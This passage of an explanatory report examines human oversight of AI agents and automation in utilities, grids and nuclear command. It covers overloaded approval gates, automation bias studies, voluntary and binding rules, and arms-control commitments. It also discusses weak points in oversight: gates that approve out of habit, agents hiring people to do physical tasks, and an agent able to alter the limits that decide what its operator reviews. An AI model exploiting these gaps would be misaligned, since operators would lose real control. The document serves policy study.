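None of this forces a utility to disconnect anything. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) notes that the American initiative isn't binding, but expects it to matter in lawsuits and insurance disputes after an attack. Actual orders have been narrower. In 2023, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to take the management pages of equipment such as routers and firewalls off the public internet, or put strict access checks in front of them, within 14 days of finding them. Lithuania's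 limits on the remote control of solar and wind farms are closer to an order to disconnect, but they mainly target suppliers from countries it considers hostile.

A US law of December 2019 set up a two-year research programme on isolating the most critical parts of the energy system, including with analogue devices. Its supporters pointed to Ukraine, where staff had restored power by hand in 2015.

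### Why operators stay connected

Distance is the most practical objection to keeping systems off the network, because a water company with dozens of pump stations would need someone at each one or its own cables between them. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that full isolation may not be feasible for such companies. It advises those that must use a telephone company's network to treat that network as hostile and encrypt their traffic with a separate device.

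Some industries also have to exchange data to work properly. An electricity company that cuts its data link to the grid operator may have to take instructions by telephone, and its neighbours would have to adapt too. Isolated systems miss security updates, and outside experts can't monitor them, so a fault or an intruder already inside could go unnoticed for longer.

The American initiative aims for weeks to months of isolated operation, while few practitioners in the SANS Institute's 2026 survey were sure they could operate manually for more than two days. Isolation is less demanding than manual operation, because a disconnected plant normally keeps its own control room. But a company that runs several plants from one distant control room could no longer control them from there, unless it had a private link that shared nothing with the disconnected networks.

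## Where a person must still act

Even when a system accepts commands over a network, an AI agent may need a person before it can finish a task. People can be involved in three ways:

| The person's role | Example | What an AI agent can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the action beforehand | A ship's master approves a voyage plan | Prepare the plan and wait |
| Does the task physically | A technician turns the key switch on a controller | Ask someone to do it |
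| Can intervene afterwards | An operator switches off automatic cooling control | Act until someone notices a problem |

A person must still act only where a task is physical or needs human approval. Military writers make a similar distinction between required human action and the option to intervene. Under a 2012 Pentagon definition in the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a person is "in the loop" if a weapon can't engage a target until an operator selects and authorises it. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it can attack without their input.

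A physical task is a strong barrier to an AI agent when it requires a key or training that few people have. It is a much weaker barrier when the person doing it only follows instructions. Lorry drivers already go where software sends them, and some websites let AI agents hire strangers.

### When is an approval real?

Jovana Davidovic of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, argues that most proposals for managing AI in warfare rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control". "A person approves it" is similarly vague in industry, where it can mean anything from a careful check to approval out of habit.

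Requiring a person's approval protects equipment only if that person can realistically refuse. They need enough time, the authority to say no, and information that doesn't come solely from the system making the request. The system must also wait for their answer before acting.

Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes changes to pump settings, and an operator has to approve each one. If checking a tank's level on a separate instrument takes 40 seconds per proposal, the operator can check 60 proposals in 40 minutes. But if the agent makes 600 proposals an hour, one operator can check only 90 of them, or 15%, and the company would need seven operators to check them all. With one operator, a system that waits for approval would add 510 proposals to its backlog every hour. A system that goes ahead after a time limit would avoid the backlog, but it would make most of the changes without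 approval.

Independent information can help a person recognise a false alarm. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system warned of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because ground radar showed no missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

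The human check on American Patriot missiles in Iraq in 2003 was much weaker. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, cites these shootdowns as an example of the errors that follow when operators have to veto an attack quickly.

### Alarm overload and over-reliance

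Nobody seems to have published a study of how well plant operators supervise AI agents. The closest evidence comes from studies of alarms and older kinds of automated advice.

In July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Under guidance from EEMUA, an association of companies that run industrial equipment, a long-run average of one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable and more than one a minute is very likely unacceptable. By that standard, even 60 approvals an hour is at the limit, although a routine approval may take less thought than an alarm.

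False alarms can also slow people's response to real ones. In a 2015 study, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the alarms in intensive care, and 99% on an ordinary ward, needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard many such alarms in the previous two hours. The researchers only observed the nurses, so other pressures at busy times may explain part of the delay.

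People also follow automated advice even when they have the information to reject it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, half of them with an automated aid. The gauges were always right, but the aid sometimes wasn't. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid.

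Expertise only partly protects people from an AI's wrong suggestions. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The researchers deliberately included wrong suggestions fairly often, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI misleads radiologists in hospitals. But it suggests that a qualified person working with an AI system isn't a fully independent check on it.

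### What the December 2025 guidance asks of owners

The joint guidance on AI in operational technology from CISA and agencies in six other countries starts from the principle that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning protection from physical harm. The agencies doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently. They also note that AI can invent plausible but false information, which an operator might act on.

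When an AI only makes recommendations, the agencies suggest putting those through the plant's existing process for approving changes. When an AI changes the control logic, they want a person to have to step in at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor. They also recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses, which would give operators independent information like Petrov had.

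The agencies tell owners to find out how an AI's false alarms compare with the number of real faults. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a real fault, and an AI catches nearly every fault but also raises an alarm on 1% of normal readings. Out of 1,000 readings, it would raise about 11 alarms, ten of them false, so an operator who learned to ignore them would usually be right.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before this happens, and their incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. Conventional automation is the more practical fallback for most plants, since few owners are sure their plants could run by hand for long.

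All of this is voluntary. The guidance also gives no figure for how many alarms or approvals one person can handle.

### Binding rules in Europe and on the American grid

The EU's AI Act classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those used as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that only schedules pumps to save electricity may fall outside this category, unless its failure could endanger people.

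Under the EU AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware that they may rely on the output too much, override it and stop the system. A company that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so the ability to intervene can be enough. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

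None of these oversight duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. It says lawmakers delayed the requirements so that companies would have technical standards and guidelines first. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on 'high-risk' AI to be delayed under EU 'omnibus' deal* lists human oversight among the obligations in this part of the Act.

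For years, NERC's binding rule *Operating Personnel Credentials* has required the organisations that control the main North American grid to staff their real-time positions with certified operators. Uncertified staff may do this work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for it. Alberta plans to keep this requirement in its version of the rule, which takes effect in July 2029, according to AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*.

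The grid rule determines who may work as an operator, but not what the software may do. Automatic controls already adjust power stations' output every few seconds without an operator approving each adjustment. The supervision requirement refers to "personnel", so it's unclear how it would apply to an AI agent. A company could presumably let an agent send commands while a certified operator remained responsible for them. Neither the EU Act nor the grid rule limits how many decisions one person may supervise.

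### Nuclear weapons

Launching nuclear weapons is subject to some of the strictest human checks. In an American underground launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys together. They confirm that the order is authentic, but the president judges whether it is wise, so much depends on what the president sees and how long there is to think about it.

The Arms Control Association has collected the public commitments to human control. Those of the United States, Britain, France and China differ in a way that matters for AI:

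| Commitment | Key wording | Does it cover the information leaders receive? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on use | Yes, if the action is "critical" |
| Britain's defence AI strategy, 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not explicitly |
| United States and China, 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
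| China's arms control white paper, 2025 | Humans take "ultimate responsibility", with weapons under human control | Not explicitly |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

The word "critical" in the 2022 text leaves much open to interpretation. An AI that picks out possible missile launches from satellite data, or ranks a president's options, could shape the decision without making it. The US Congress's version of the commitment covers only the execution of the president's decisions. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a White House ban on AI "intended" to remove the human from these steps. Such a ban might not cover an AI that leaves the person in place but supplies nearly all their information.

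*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), by the head of the Arms Control Association, warns that leaders with little time to decide could be choosing among responses devised by algorithms. It quotes the commander of America's nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret vast amounts of data. Neither this statement nor the rest of the public record establishes whether an AI is recommending targets.

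In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States also promise procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis, but they don't define the phrase. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and by common estimates a president would have perhaps ten minutes to decide how to respond. AI could save some of those minutes by analysing sensor data faster. Higgins (2025) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation sees this as a potential benefit for early warning, though one with serious risks. Leaders' procedures would determine whether they spent the saved time thinking or had to respond sooner.

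Outsiders cannot verify these promises. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) calls the principle of a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, because countries have no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies that keep command systems containing AI under human control. Kimball would go further by physically disconnecting AI used in early warning from launch authority and banning the use of AI-assisted software to choose nuclear targets.

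### Gates removed and added since 2025

Companies and regulators tend to remove required human steps that are frequent, tedious or expensive. Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than beginners do, and some payment schemes let a shopper sign one mandate instead of confirming each purchase. New American licensing rules allow some reactors to operate with fewer staff, and surveyors can now inspect parts of some ships by camera. The EU, by contrast, delayed oversight duties that were not yet in force, so companies can go without them for another 16 months.

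New requirements for human involvement have often followed an accident. Amazon started requiring a colleague's review for access to live systems after an outage involving its coding agent. The voluntary code for autonomous ships is an exception, since regulators wrote it while such ships were still rare.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. This is the most prominent new commitment, but also one of the vaguest. Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The second phrase is much narrower and would let an AI act alone in smaller operations. Neither government has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and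 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

China had declined to join an earlier non-binding pledge on human control of nuclear weapons, which 60 countries adopted in Seoul in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. Kimball says the United States dropped a passage on human control of nuclear weapons from the published version of its declaration on military AI, and that efforts to promote the declaration have stalled under Trump.

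### When people make decisions worse

Some decisions have to be made faster than a person can make them. When a power line develops a fault, protective equipment may have to disconnect the line within a tenth of a second. If an operator had to approve this first, the fault would damage the line or spread to the rest of the grid.

People can also overrule a machine that is right. In July 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The automatic warning system on one instructed its crew to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The other crew also descended, as their own system had instructed, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

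Experiments suggest that this problem isn't limited to emergencies. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. As AI improves, human approval could therefore reduce accuracy in more tasks. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), the US government makes the related argument that AI will reduce unintentional harm in warfare by giving commanders a better picture of the situation.

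These are good reasons to automate some decisions, but they don't justify giving a general AI agent the same freedom. The line protection and the collision warning system each do one narrow job, and engineers have tested them for decades. Average accuracy is also a poor guide when one rare mistake could destroy equipment or kill people. A human approver who makes a thousand routine decisions slightly worse may still be worth having if they stop one irreversible mistake.

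When an approver is overloaded, it is usually better to send them fewer proposals. The water company could let its agent change pump settings within fixed limits and send only the unusual proposals to the operator. If one proposal in 50 were unusual, the operator would review 12 an hour instead of 600, with five minutes for each. The limits would have to be in the pump's controller, where the agent couldn't change them, because otherwise the agent would be deciding which of its own proposals the operator sees.
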